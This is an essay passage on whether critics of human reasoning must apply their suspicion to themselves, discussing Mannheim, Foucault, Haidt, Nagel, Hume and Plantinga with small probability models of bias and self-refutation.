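In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim describes how political opponents began by suspecting one another's particular statements and went on to suspect one another's whole way of thinking. Marxists had done this to the middle class but not to themselves. Mannheim thought that to be consistent, they would have to treat every outlook, including their own, as the outlook of some group at some time.

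He accepted that this applied to him too, but denied that it made all opinions equally good. A conservative and a liberal may each see part of society clearly because of their positions in it, just as people on different sides of a house each see part of it. He also exempted mathematics and much of natural science, because nobody can tell from "two times two is four" who first worked it out.

Mannheim thought that intellectuals were in the best position to combine the partial views, because they come from every class and share an education that exposes them to the opposing views of their time. He called them *relatively* unattached, so he wasn't claiming that they had no interests. The lawyers who had also worked as mediators misjudged fewer of their own cases, which gives the idea a little support. But the debaters' beliefs shifted when they were assigned a side, even though they had spent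 years arguing both sides of questions. Intellectuals also need posts, patrons and readers. And Mannheim, an academic, had concluded that people like himself were best able to see society as a whole, and his own method requires us to examine conclusions of that kind.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault didn't think anyone could detach themselves in this way. He argues in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) that power and knowledge produce each other. Prison staff watch inmates, examine them and keep files on them. This allows experts on criminals to study the inmates and use what they learn to tell prisons what to do. The arrangement affects which questions the experts ask and whose answers count, even if they don't lie or get rich and their findings are accurate. So Foucault's suspicion isn't mainly about self-interest. It applies most to psychiatry, criminology and other sciences that study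 people, and much less to physics.

Foucault didn't claim to stand outside all this. He held a chair at the Collège de France, one of the most prestigious posts in French academia, and said in a 1977 interview that he had never written anything but fictions, though he added that this didn't mean they contained no truth. He offered detailed history instead of a general theory, and he thought that prisoners and patients often knew things about prisons and hospitals that the experts had left out. Other historians can check his histories against the archives, and they have disputed quite a few. It is less clear why a reader who accepts the histories should object to the prison. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas complained that Foucault plainly took sides but never gave a standard for doing so.

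In *Straw Dogs* (2002), the English philosopher John Gray extends the suspicion to the whole species. He argues that humans are animals like any others and that, if Darwin was right, the human mind serves evolutionary success, not truth. He draws on Trivers's idea that natural selection can favour self-deception. He thinks the belief that people will use reason to take charge of their future is left over from the Christian belief in salvation.

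Gray doesn't claim to be an exception to his account of humans. But he treats Darwin's theory as a discovery, so he must think that human reasoning sometimes reaches the truth. That exposes him to the self-defeat form of the objection, which says that an argument against reason removes its own support. He also recommends contemplation in place of plans to improve the world, and ends the book by asking whether the aim of life could be simply to see, which seems hard to square with his view that the human mind isn't made for truth.

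### Haidt and the "rationalist delusion"

Haidt draws on more experiments than any of the other writers. In *The Righteous Mind*, he calls the worship of reason the "rationalist delusion". The American Conservative quotes his explanation that when a group of people make something sacred, they lose the ability to think clearly about it. In a passage reprinted in Mockingbird's *Surviving November Pt 2* (2012), he returns to Tetlock's comparison with politicians and says that people try to persuade themselves as well as others.

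The Believer's *Jonathan Haidt* (2005), an interview by the philosopher Tamler Sommers, describes Haidt's best-known experiment. Participants hear about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Almost everyone immediately says this was wrong, and many mention the danger to any children. When the experimenter reminds them of the contraception, they try another reason, and the experimenter answers that too. Eventually some laugh nervously and say they can't explain it but just know it is wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He takes it as evidence that people know something is wrong by one process and explain why by another.

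Haidt's suspicion is about moral judgments, including political ones, and he told Sommers that it holds "for most people, most of the time". He didn't exempt himself. He had said that slavery in the American South was plain exploitation, but that the veiling of women could belong to a coherent morality. Sommers asked whether he had felt more strongly about one than the other and found a reason afterwards. Haidt answered that, consistent with his theory, he had "never looked at the other side". In his defence, he said that his first reaction to the treatment of women in Muslim and Hindu cultures had been negative, and that it had taken him a while to get over it. Earlier, when Sommers asked what made it true that people in authority should take care of those below them, Haidt said he felt like a subject in one of his own experiments.

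These answers are disarming, but Haidt loses little by admitting that he is one-sided, because his theory predicts it. Like Mercier and Sperber, he mostly trusts groups, provided that their members can find one another's mistakes and are on good enough terms to listen. For public policy, he cautiously favours utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. Gray, another critic of reason, objected that people in a morally diverse society may not agree enough about harm to base policies on it. Big Think, defending Haidt, replies that Haidt's own theory predicts this disagreement.

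### The same discount for everyone

All of these writers have to answer the consistency form of the reflexive objection. The critics say that people's interests bias their arguments. But critics are people too, and they gain readers, distinction or allies from their criticism. Nothing shows that they are exempt, so we should discount their arguments just as they discount other people's.

The demand is that critics of reason judge their own arguments by the standard they apply to everyone else's, which doesn't imply that the critics are wrong. Suppose Karim tells the staff to ignore Ruth's case because everybody argues for their own advantage. He may be right about everybody, but if the staff believe him, they should ignore his case too and decide from the timesheets and the accounts.

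The more strongly a critic thinks interests distort argument, the more he has to doubt his own arguments. The debaters' beliefs about the facts shifted only slightly. A critic who claims no more than this can easily admit that his own beliefs may have shifted as much and still maintain his criticism.

Others go much further. Minozzi and Neblo (2015), in *Thrasymachus's Blush*, quote the political scientists Lodge and Taber, who say that human beings are "consummate rationalizers, but rarely are we rational", and that conscious deliberation does little more than justify feelings. Anyone who believed this would have little reason to trust the reasoning in Lodge and Taber's own book. Minozzi and Neblo answer that the experiments don't show that people give unwelcome arguments no weight, so they support a weaker claim. In one experiment, people almost stopped favouring the studies they agreed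 with when they had to consider how they would have judged the same methods if the result had been the opposite. If critics take a precaution like this, we have less reason to discount what they say.

Critics who have done well out of criticising reason are easy to find. Leon Wieseltier, then literary editor of The New Republic, complained there in *The Fear of Reason* (2011) that psychologists and economists keep discovering that people aren't usually rational, and that they build careers and reputations on this finding. Haidt's curriculum vitae includes a book prize for *The Righteous Mind* in 2013, and places on two magazines' lists of the world's leading thinkers for 2012 and 2013.

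A prize awarded for a finished book can have influenced it only if the author hoped to win one. Some critics gained very little from their work. Nietzsche paid to have *Beyond Good and Evil* printed, and it sold little more than a hundred copies in its first year. Marx and Engels never published *The German Ideology*. *The Classics, Beginnings, Part 1a* (2014) quotes Marx's later remark that they had willingly left the manuscript to "the gnawing criticism of the mice", since they had written it mainly to clear up their own ideas.

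Even a critic with no readers could have an interest, because he may enjoy feeling less deceived than his neighbours. But it matters more whether the interest favours one conclusion over another. A psychologist who discovered that people reason much better than anyone had supposed would probably find an audience too, since some of the reward is for being surprising, and hopeful findings can also surprise people.

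Defenders of reason have interests too. The American Conservative says intellectuals would see the self-interest at once if athletes wanted rule by the strong or models wanted rule by the beautiful. They may be slower to see it when clever people recommend that everyone listen to reason. Philosophers teach argument for a living, and Wieseltier was teaching a seminar on the medieval philosopher Maimonides. He jokes that his students offered little resistance to his "intellectually devastating" attack on a rival philosophy because they had signed up for a winter of rationalism. If both sides have about as much to gain, self-interest is a roughly equal reason to discount each side's arguments, so pointing to motives doesn't advance either case.

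### Claiming an exemption, or doing without one

Critics of reason can't rely on their own feeling of impartiality, because of the bias blind spot. Yet they often exempt someone from their suspicion. Some sceptics about democracy want to give less political power to voters they consider incompetent, and would presumably keep their own votes. *Skepticism and human reason* (Crooked Timber, 2023) objects to such arguments, although it starts from Mercier and Sperber's account and doesn't assume that individuals are generally rational either. A low opinion of individual reasoning is therefore not enough by itself to decide whose reasoning to trust in politics.

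In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor set out what he called the strong programme, which aimed to explain scientific beliefs by their causes, including social ones. He thought Mannheim had lacked the nerve to explain mathematics and natural science this way. Bloor said that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, and that their explanations must apply to sociology too.

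He replied to the objection that this would refute his own theory by saying that it would do so only if having a social cause made a belief false, which it doesn't. For example, the hotel's manager told the staff on the telephone that he had written to Ruth, and they believe it because he told them. Their belief has a social cause, and that cause is a perfectly good one.

Bloor's reply is sound, but most critics of reason want to cast doubt on beliefs merely by finding their causes, and they can't do that if true beliefs have social causes as often as false ones do. Karim has to show that Ruth's interest would have led her to her belief whether or not it was true. Then he has to explain why the same isn't true of his own beliefs.

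Psychologists can also reply that their experiments don't depend on their honesty. Anyone who doubts that people reject their own arguments when they think the arguments are a stranger's can repeat the experiment with a few hundred people. If the result is the same, the original researchers' motives hardly matter, just as Ruth's motives stopped mattering once the staff had rung the manager.

A repetition is most convincing when the person who does it would have preferred a different result. Suppose a team of psychologists would gain from a striking finding. They would report it with a probability of 0.8 if it were real, and 0.3 if it weren't, because they might analyse the data several ways and publish whichever version worked. A reader who began at 50 per cent should now believe the finding with a probability of

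(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 8/11,

or about 73 per cent. Now a second team, which would rather the effect didn't exist, repeats the experiment. They would report the effect with a probability of 0.6 if it were real but only 0.05 if it weren't. If they report it, the odds rise from 8 to 3 to 32 to 1, which is 97 per cent. A second team as eager as the first would have raised the figure only to 88 per cent. If the reluctant team reports that it found nothing, the reader should go back to about 53 per cent.

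The claim that numerate people are more partisan fit a low view of human reasoning, and it lost much of its support when other researchers repeated the experiment. They didn't have to settle whether Kahan and his colleagues had wanted the claim to be true.

This reply doesn't cover everything that critics say, however. Other people can repeat an experiment, but the critic chose what to study and decided what the results implied about human nature, and the critic's interests could still have influenced those decisions. For example, Minozzi and Neblo call the evidence for moral dumbfounding surprisingly weak, since it rests mainly on an unpublished paper with a small sample of college students and modest effects.

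They also doubt that participants had run out of reasons. If nobody found out about Julie and Mark, it is hard to see how anyone came to judge them. A real juror or friend couldn't be sure that neither had exploited the other, so participants may have kept returning to the possible harm because they didn't believe the story's assurances. Minozzi and Neblo add that what the pair did was almost certainly reckless, even if it turned out well, so a participant who said that it could have gone badly wrong would have had a good reason.

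Clarke reaches a similar verdict in *SIM and the city*. He thinks the evidence from Haidt and his collaborators makes it plausible, but does not yet decisively show, that reasoning plays a smaller part in moral judgment than psychologists had supposed. But he considers the same evidence a very unpromising basis for philosophical conclusions.

### The exchange in the New York Times

In the autumn of 2012, two philosophers raised the reflexive objection against Haidt in The Stone, the New York Times's philosophy series. The blog post *In-Groups Defend Their Turf* quotes both columns, and its title suggests that philosophers, too, have turf to defend.

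Michael P. Lynch, in *A Vote for Reason*, pointed out that "the judgment that reasons play no role in judgment is itself a judgment", and that Haidt had defended that judgment with reasons. If those reasons convinced Lynch, reasons could play a role in judgment. Haidt urged lovers of truth to look hard at the evidence and see reasoning for what it is, which sounded to Lynch like using reason to show that reason is flawed. Lynch also wanted to preserve the hope of a democracy in which citizens exchange reasons.

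In *Haidt's Problem with Plato*, Gary Gutting agreed that if Haidt was right about the limits of reason, he had contradicted himself by writing a book of reasons. Gutting also thought Haidt had been unfair to Plato. The intuitions Plato trusted came from a long education of the body, the feelings and the mind, in a society that supported it. Gutting hoped that intuitions like these, tested in responsible discussion, would replace the snap judgments that Haidt had rightly found in so much of moral life.

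Haidt (2012), in *Reasons Matter (When Intuitions Don't Object)*, replied that he had never said reasons were irrelevant. Four of the six links in his model of moral judgment involve reasoning. He claimed that reasons are much weaker than intuitions and persuade people on moral and political questions only in special circumstances.

Haidt explained this with a map. The horizontal axis runs from acts that feel wrong to a person, on the left, to acts that feel all right. The vertical axis runs from having reasons to condemn an act, at the bottom, to having reasons to approve of it. People are comfortable in only two corners, where their feelings and their reasons agree. If you condemn Julie and Mark and a libertarian refutes your reasons, she moves you up the map but not across it, so what they did still feels wrong but you can no longer say why. He thinks most political arguments go like this,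 with each side working on the other's reasons, which doesn't change minds.

He therefore wants to deal with feelings first. He praises a group in Tallahassee, Florida, that usually has citizens and local leaders from both parties eat together before they talk about politics. Once people feel friendly, good arguments may move them "at least a trace".

Haidt said that he had followed the same advice in *The Righteous Mind*. He used the first two chapters to tell his own story, with historical anecdotes, quotations from the ancients and metaphors, to "tune up" his readers' intuitions. He left most of the scientific evidence for the next two chapters. He asked whether this was manipulative, like putting a drug in the water supply, and answered that it was no more manipulative than Martin Luther King's use of metaphor.

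This is a good answer to Lynch, whose argument works only against someone who thinks that reasons do nothing. But it makes the consistency form harder for Haidt to answer. He has told readers that he chose part of the book to make them feel he was right before they saw the evidence. They are now in a position like that of the woman in Vavova's example, who learns that a video may have affected how she read the data on pets. Someone who found Haidt's evidence overwhelming has a reason to wonder how it would have looked without the stories.

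Unlike that woman's experimenters, Haidt told his readers what he was doing, though not until page 50, when he had presumably done most of the tuning. Readers can go back to the evidence, look up the studies and read his critics. Haidt says he welcomes philosophers as critics because they read him carefully, including the footnotes, and don't turn his argument into a straw man. He wishes politicians did the same, but he thinks they don't because they answer to teammates and funders rather than to one another.

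### A captain, a helmsman and a blush

Haidt also cited the rapid change in American opinion on gay marriage as evidence that intuitions matter more than arguments. He said that nobody had come up with good new arguments. In his account, older people had grown up when homosexuality was hidden and considered shameful, and many still felt disgust at it. Younger people knew gay couples and didn't feel that disgust, so the arguments persuaded them.

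Minozzi and Neblo offer a way to answer this, though gay marriage isn't their example. They ask us to imagine a ship whose captain sets a course every few hours, while the helmsman adjusts the wheel every couple of minutes. The helmsman performs nearly all the actions, but we can't explain where the ship ends up without the captain. In the same way, people might reason about morality only occasionally and still change their later immediate reactions. Young people could grow up knowing gay couples partly because others had spent decades arguing that gay people shouldn't have to hide. Haidt's experiments test judgments made within minutes, so they can't rule this out, but Minozzi and Neblo don't show how often it happens.

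They also think Haidt's model does not allow for an intuition to be wrong, and illustrate this with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch. She should accept, because her first choice had a one in three chance of being right, and whenever it was wrong the car is behind the remaining door. Students often agree with every step of a proof and still insist that switching makes no difference.

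The students sound much like Haidt's dumbfounded participants, but no teacher concludes that their intuition is as good as the proof. The teacher expects them to accept the proof eventually because of other things they believe. Minozzi and Neblo think that people can discover moral mistakes in a similar way. The comparison is encouraging but not exact, since a doubtful student can play the game a hundred times and count the cars, and no test that simple would settle an argument about Julie and Mark.

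Minozzi and Neblo take their title from Plato's *Republic*, in which the sophist Thrasymachus says that justice is whatever benefits the stronger. Socrates forces him into one admission after another, and he sweats and then blushes. Minozzi and Neblo ask why he blushes. If arguments were only tools for getting his way, he might be annoyed when one failed, but he would have nothing to be ashamed of. They conclude that Thrasymachus is a cynic only in theory, and that like nearly everyone he feels bound to respond to good reasons.

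There is a less flattering possibility, which is that he may have blushed because he was known for winning arguments and had just lost one in front of an audience. A press secretary might blush at that too. But the loss would hurt his reputation only if the audience could tell that his argument had failed and thought less of him for it. So even a complete cynic would have reason to find better arguments if he had listeners like these.

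### The post that Haidt withdrew

In the spring of 2012, Haidt wrote a blog post called "Conservatives good, Republican party bad". On 21 May, a few months before the exchange, he announced in *I retract my Republican-Party-Bad post* that his readers had convinced him he was wrong, and explained how he thought it had happened.

Haidt had been preparing to appear on Tavis Smiley's television show, and Smiley's new book about poverty had moved him and made him angry at the Republicans. He then read an essay by two political analysts, Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein, saying that the Republican Party was the problem in Washington. Haidt assumed Ornstein was a conservative because of where he worked, so the essay looked bipartisan. He says his feelings had put him in the mood to ask whether he *could* believe its claim, and that he took the essay as permission.

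Some readers pointed out that Haidt had interpreted the Republican politician Eric Cantor as uncharitably as possible. Cantor's basic point was that everyone should contribute something, and Haidt had once made a similar point. Others said that Republicans had a principled reason to refuse any new taxes, because for decades they had seen leaders agree to spending cuts that never came. One linked to a point-by-point reply to Mann and Ornstein. Haidt granted that someone could make a case against the Democrats, or against both parties equally, and that he hadn't listened to both sides before giving a verdict.

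The episode is awkward for a strong version of Haidt's theory, because readers he didn't know had changed his mind about party politics by giving him reasons in writing. Haidt thought it fitted the theory well, because he had never said that reason was powerless, only that people reasoning on their own are bad at finding the truth, and because the readers had been civil.

It was also an unusually easy case, since Haidt was known for telling each side to listen to the other and would have looked foolish if he had refused to listen himself. One reader advised him to stick to his "competitive advantage", explaining people's behaviour in a way that both left and right could hear. Haidt replied, "Point granted, chastisement accepted." Having a reputation for fairness to protect may well have helped him see that his readers were right.

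## Whether scepticism about reason refutes itself

Haidt could accept his readers' reasons because he had never said that reasons were worthless. Anyone who does say so will have trouble with the first reader who asks why she should believe it, because whatever he offers her will be a reason. The self-defeat form of the reflexive objection turns this embarrassment into an argument:

1. According to the sceptic, reasoning never gives anyone good grounds for a conclusion.
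2. The sceptic reached that conclusion by reasoning.
3. So if the sceptic is right, he has no good grounds for saying so.

Under the consistency form of the objection, critics must discount their own arguments as much as they discount other people's, so a sceptic who thinks all reasoning is worthless must discount their own argument entirely. But this doesn't show that the sceptic is wrong. Reasoning might be worthless even if nobody could have good grounds for thinking so, just as everybody in a house might be asleep even though nobody there could report it.

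In *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, Machuca uses Fumerton's distinction between two ways an argument can refute itself. An argument refutes itself formally if its conclusion contradicts its premises, as when someone studies a thousand arguments and concludes that nobody has ever argued. It refutes itself epistemically, as the sceptic's argument does, if nobody would be justified in accepting its premises if its conclusion were true.

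### A challenge that has to use reason

The sceptic may complain that anyone who defends reason by arguing assumes what is in dispute. Nagel (1997), in *The last word*, answers that this complaint assumes there is a fairer procedure, in which people weigh the reasons for and against reasoning while suspending judgement about it. Most sources of belief can be tested this way. The staff could set aside Ruth's word about the hotel, for example, and ring the manager. But any objection to reasoning as a whole is itself a reason, and somebody has to judge whether it is a good one. A defender who answers with an argument is therefore only using the reasoning that the sceptic's objection already calls for.

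The charge of self-refutation works even against a sceptic who asserts nothing and only raises doubts. He can escape it by refusing to give any reasons, but then he hasn't given anyone else a reason to doubt.

Nagel's argument is compatible with a lot of bad reasoning. According to First Things' *The (Very) Last Word*, he doesn't claim that reason is absolutely certain or that some set of beliefs can never be revised. He says only that we can't criticise *some* claims of reason "without employing reason at some other point". Karim relies on reason in this way whenever he uses arithmetic to attack Ruth's theory of profit.

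Nagel also argues that certain ways of thinking are objective, meaning that they don't belong to any particular point of view, because we can't question them without using them. The philosopher A. W. Moore, in *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism*, is sympathetic but doubts that this follows. People can sometimes discuss a form of reasoning without using it. Suppose Karim argues that if the oak had come, the yard would be full, but the yard isn't full, so the oak hasn't come. Logicians call this *modus tollens*, and they could perhaps debate whether it is valid without reasoning that way.

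Nagel can reply that they would still need some logic or other. Moore answers that the more loosely Nagel describes what everyone has to use, the less his argument shows. For example, everyone who argues about right and wrong has to use some kind of moral reasoning, but each kind might still depend on its users' point of view.

People may be unable to do without reasoning, but that tells them very little about how often it goes wrong. To find that out, they have to study how people actually think. Nagel tends to regard such study as a threat to the authority of reason. Blackburn, in *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word*, can't see why it must be one, since philosophers who explain something don't always mean to explain it away.

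### How much the sceptic claims

People who distrust reasoning may mean that it is never reliable, that it is no better than chance when the reasoner's interests are at stake, that it is somewhat biased in those cases, or only that it is biased when people reason alone. A small model shows how much of its own support each claim would undermine if it were true.

Suppose a certain kind of argument gives the right answer to yes-or-no questions in a proportion *p* of cases. A reader has no opinion on one such question and knows only that an argument of this kind gave the answer "yes". If mistakes are equally common in both directions, she should assign "yes" a probability of *p*.

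"Never reliable" could mean that reasoning is always wrong, so that *p* is 0. Reasoning would then be very useful, since people could believe the opposite of its conclusions. The claim would also be impossible to argue for, because if an argument of this kind correctly concluded that *p* was 0, *p* would not be 0.

More plausibly, the sceptic means that reasoning is no better than tossing a coin, so that *p* is 0.5. This could be true, and an argument could happen to reach it. But anyone who accepted the conclusion would have to treat that argument as a coin toss too, so neither it nor a hundred more like it would move her from the 50 per cent where she started.

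Now suppose that the question is whether *p* is as low as 0.7, and the argument answers "yes". A reader who applies that figure to the argument itself should be 70 per cent confident of its conclusion. She would be surer if she had exempted it, but it has kept some of its force. If two more arguments of the same kind independently agree, the odds rise to

(0.7/0.3)³ = 343/27,

or about 93 per cent. A critic who makes this modest claim can therefore build a strong case out of weak arguments, while a critic who says that *p* is 0.5 can't build one at all.

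The charge of self-refutation applies only if the critic's argument is of the kind it criticises, and often it isn't. Suppose psychologists find that people do no better than chance when they judge their own fair share of some money. The psychologists are judging other people's shares, so even a highly significant result gives them no reason to doubt their own reasoning in the study.

It is harder for critics to exempt themselves from the claim that reasoning is no better than chance wherever interests are at stake. If interests include only money, a psychologist on a fixed salary may be exempt. But if they also include status, reputation and allies, nearly every published argument has an interest behind it, including the psychologist's. A critic who defines interests that broadly can't comfortably also say that they reduce reasoning to chance.

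The claim that people reason with bias when alone is the least likely to refute itself, because an argument formed alone can later be tested by others. Mercier and Sperber may have been one-sided when they first thought of their theory, but other people have been criticising it in print since 2011.

An argument can belong to several groups, and it is not always easy to decide which one to judge it by. The study in which people rejected their own arguments came from researchers who would gain from a striking result, but it was also an experiment, and a second experiment gave much the same answer. The proportion of sound conclusions might be quite different among arguments from people with something to gain, among experiments, and among experiments supported by a second one. It seems sensible to use the narrowest group for which anyone has a record, but critics and defenders of reason will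 both be tempted to pick the group that suits them.

### Biases that may affect their discoverers

In 1981 the philosopher L. J. Cohen argued that nobody could use human reasoning to show that people's underlying ability to reason was systematically biased, because that would be like using a scale to weigh itself. In *Self-reflexive cognitive bias*, Mugg and Khalidi (2021) think this goes too far, because human reasoning has different parts, and people can use one to test another. They agree with the philosopher Edward Stein that people who reason badly in some situations need not do so in all of them. But Stein also admitted that it is hard to tell which principles a researcher is relying on, so a faulty one might go unnoticed.

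Mugg and Khalidi think this sometimes produces a real paradox. Their simplest version of the story is in *Do We Have a 'Bias Bias'?*, on the Blog of the APA. A research team finds that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. A "pesky post-doc" points out that if everyone does this, the team probably did it too and should distrust its result. A "pragmatic professor" replies that if they reject the result because they were biased, then the bias they reported exists. So if the team members are right, they have reason to think they are wrong, and vice versa.

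This resembles the liar paradox, in which a man says he is lying, and his statement seems to be true only if it is false. One difference is that evidence comes in degrees, so the research team alternates between thinking its result well supported and thinking it less well supported, rather than between true and false as the liar's listener does.

Mugg and Khalidi examine four cases and think that two of them can avoid paradox. One concerns how people's theories affect what they observe. Charles Darwin saw no signs of glaciers when he collected rocks in Wales in 1831, but in 1842, after learning the theory of glaciation, he found the evidence overwhelming. The psychologist William Brewer wrote about this effect and later admitted that he and his colleagues had been so eager to demonstrate it that they emphasised the examples that suited them. No paradox follows, because nobody disputes that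 the effect exists. The argument is over how large it is and how much harm it does, so Brewer can say that he was subject to the effect himself and still admit that he exaggerated it in others.

The other case where critics can escape self-refutation is the Dunning–Kruger effect, the supposed tendency of people who are bad at something not to realise it. In one study, 95 first-year medical students practised resuscitation. Only three thought they had failed, but an examiner failed 36. Critics say that much of the evidence for the effect is a statistical illusion, partly because random numbers produce the same pattern when researchers plot them in the usual way. David Dunning replied that the critics were accusing him of an incompetence he was unaware of, which he called "delicious irony" and took as some evidence for his theory. The critics can answer that he just made a mistake about statistics,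 since people can be confident and wrong without having the bias he describes.

Mugg and Khalidi can't resolve the remaining two cases, and they helped to create one of them. The psychologists Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon proposed that people tend to explain things by their inherent features. For example, when people are asked why orange juice is drunk at breakfast, they mention its refreshing smell and not the fruit growers' advertising campaign of the 1920s. Khalidi and Mugg objected that Cimpian and Salomon were doing the same thing, because they explained people's answers by an inherent feature of the mind. But this objection blames the error on a tendency in the minds of Cimpian and Salomon, so it seems to confirm that the tendency exists.

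The last case is the "bias bias", the tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error, or no error at all. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that many of his colleagues have it. His view is easy to sympathise with, since Wikipedia listed more than 175 biases when Mugg and Khalidi wrote their blog post. But by proposing the bias bias, Gigerenzer has added another. He also suggests that some researchers have an academic interest in questioning people's reasonableness, and Mugg and Khalidi point out that he is himself questioning the reasonableness of researchers.

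These two cases are less paradoxical than they look. Suppose that Gigerenzer's claim has three equally likely explanations to begin with: that psychologists in general, including him, are too quick to see biases, that none of them are, or that only he is. If he has the tendency, he will report a bias bias with a probability of 0.9, and if he doesn't, with a probability of 0.1. Once he has reported one, the probability that psychologists in general have the tendency is

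0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9) = 9/19,

or about 47 per cent. The probability that only he has it is also 47 per cent, and the probability that nobody has it has fallen to 5. So his report is good evidence that somebody is too quick to see biases, and no evidence at all about whether it is his colleagues or just him.

The post-doc and the professor can stop arguing once they agree that the team might have been biased. The post-doc never needed to claim more than that, and the possibility of bias doesn't prove the professor's conclusion. They need evidence from people or methods that the suspected bias wouldn't affect. Mugg and Khalidi would reply that other researchers may share the bias. They also say that critics who blame a one-off mistake must show why it isn't an example of the bias, which seems fair.

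They call claims like Gigerenzer's "self-undermining" rather than self-refuting, and don't conclude that research on bias is worthless. They expect the problem only with biases that affect scientific reasoning, are hard to avoid, and arise in situations like those of the research itself. Doctors often forget to consider how common a disease is, for example, but researchers who study that mistake can easily correct it in their own calculations. Myside bias is a much better candidate. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson ended a long review of the evidence for confirmation bias by conceding that the review might be an example of it. He said he could hardly rule this out without denying his own conclusion.

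### Doubts that multiply

A researcher who accepts that she may be biased still has to estimate by how much, and that estimate could be wrong too. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume argued that doubts of this kind have no natural end. Even a mathematician sometimes makes mistakes, so he should consider how often he has reasoned wrongly and lower his confidence to match. But he could be mistaken in that judgement as well, so he should allow for that, then for a mistake in the allowance, and so on for ever. Hume thought that each new doubt must reduce confidence further, however slightly, until no belief remained.

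Millican (2018) suggests in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that Hume may have thought of repeated checking as something like passing a message down a line of people. Suppose each person passes on a yes-or-no message correctly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise reverses it. The message is 95 per cent likely to be right after one person, 67 per cent after ten, and hardly better than a guess after fifty. Confidence reduced to "nothing" in this sense means having no idea whether the message is true, rather than being sure that it is false.

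But checking one's own record is different from passing on a message. Millican imagines someone who has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. Past results suggest that this person gets such equations right 95 per cent of the time, so it would be worth paying $50 to insure against a mistake. Hume is right that this figure is itself uncertain, but if the true figure is as likely to be 97 as 93, the chance that the answer is right is still 95 per cent. The philosopher Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, made the related objection that people who check their judgement and get a favourable result should trust it more, not less.

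Millican's main objection is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to go on checking for ever. It makes sense to look at one's record with equations, and to count again if the count seems doubtful. But very few people have a record of how well they assess their records, and nobody has one for the level after that. Without a record, the further doubts have no basis. With one, someone who discovers that previous estimates were regularly three points too high should lower 95 per cent to 92 and pay up to $80 for the insurance.

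People who overrate their own fairness are in that position. Most of their errors go the same way and so don't cancel out, which gives them good reason to lower their confidence, but only by as much as the evidence suggests. Hume left his argument out when he rewrote his philosophy in 1748, and Millican takes this as a sign that he had come to see its weakness. This is a charitable conjecture. The philosopher David Stove called the argument one of the worst "ever to impose itself on a man of genius". *Scepticism with regard to Reason* describes this verdict as extreme but not untypical of the argument's critics.

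### Doubts that swing back

Hume knew of the reply that sceptical arguments refute themselves because, if they are strong, reason must have some force, and if they are weak, they can't overthrow it. He thought this reply unfair. He pictured reason as a ruler whose enemy has to rely on her authority, because he uses rational arguments against her. As his arguments weaken her authority, they also lose their own force, until both "vanish away into nothing".

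On this view, the sceptic's argument defeats itself only after it has defeated everything else, so its self-defeat does not rescue the beliefs it attacked. Machuca mentions that the philosopher Andrew Moon makes a similar point about arguments from evolution. An argument may defeat itself and still defeat the beliefs it was aimed at, much as a bomb destroys itself along with the building.

Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, used self-defeat against people who believe in both evolution and naturalism, roughly the view that nothing like God exists. He asked them to consider

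P(R | N & E & C),

the probability that human faculties are reliable (R), given naturalism (N), evolution (E) and a description of the faculties people have and the beliefs they produce (C). Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, and false beliefs might do that too. Plantinga concluded that nobody can say what this probability is. So anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution has a reason to doubt everything he believes, including naturalism and evolution. Plantinga added that even if selection had given people reliable eyes and memories, it might not have made them reliable about logic, mathematics or science.

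This argument, like Gray's, depends on how often false beliefs are as useful as true ones. When McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution might have favoured, only flattering beliefs about oneself met their requirements. This is some evidence against Plantinga's argument, but it is much weaker for beliefs about science than for beliefs about finding food, because our ancestors didn't need to be right about physics to survive.

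Suppose, though, that Plantinga's argument works. The naturalist now doubts all his reasoning, including the reasoning that made him doubt. Having lost his reason for doubt, he trusts his faculties again. But then the argument looks as good as it did before, and he doubts them again. Plantinga says that after a few rounds of this we may be excused for giving up and joining Hume in a game of backgammon.

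Machuca finds the same loop in the view that people should give an equally qualified opponent's opinion as much weight as their own. If such an opponent rejects this view, its supporter should become less sure of it. But then she has less reason to give her opponent's opinion equal weight, so she becomes more sure of the view again.

The loop is at its worst when trust is all or nothing. Suppose instead that trust in reasoning runs from 0 to 1, and that a sceptical argument, if fully trusted, would reduce it from 1 to 0. Someone who half trusts the argument should reduce her trust in reasoning by half that amount, to 0.5. She then has no reason to raise or lower it. Real trust is harder to measure, and nothing guarantees that people would settle at that point. But the example shows that an argument can weaken trust in itself without trapping people in an endless loop, although it then reduces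 their trust by less than the sceptic wanted.

Hume himself relied on human nature. He said that people can't help judging any more than they can help breathing, and that doubts about reason become too strained after a step or two to have much effect.

### Kicking away the ladder

Ancient sceptics already faced the charge that their arguments refuted themselves. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek doctor and philosopher who probably lived around AD 200, argued at length that proof doesn't exist. He then let an opponent ask whether this argument was itself a proof (Sienkiewicz 2022, *Proof against Proof*). If it wasn't, nobody had to believe it, and if it was, at least one proof existed.

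Sienkiewicz points out that the opponent overlooks arguments that fall short of proof but are still persuasive. Karim couldn't prove that the price of oak would rise, but what he told Ruth about the supplier's yards was worth hearing. Sextus himself suggests that the sceptic finds his own arguments convincing without thinking that they prove anything. Most modern critics of reason could say the same, since psychologists rely on evidence and rarely on proof. But this reply helps them only if their low opinion of reasoning still allows evidence to be persuasive.

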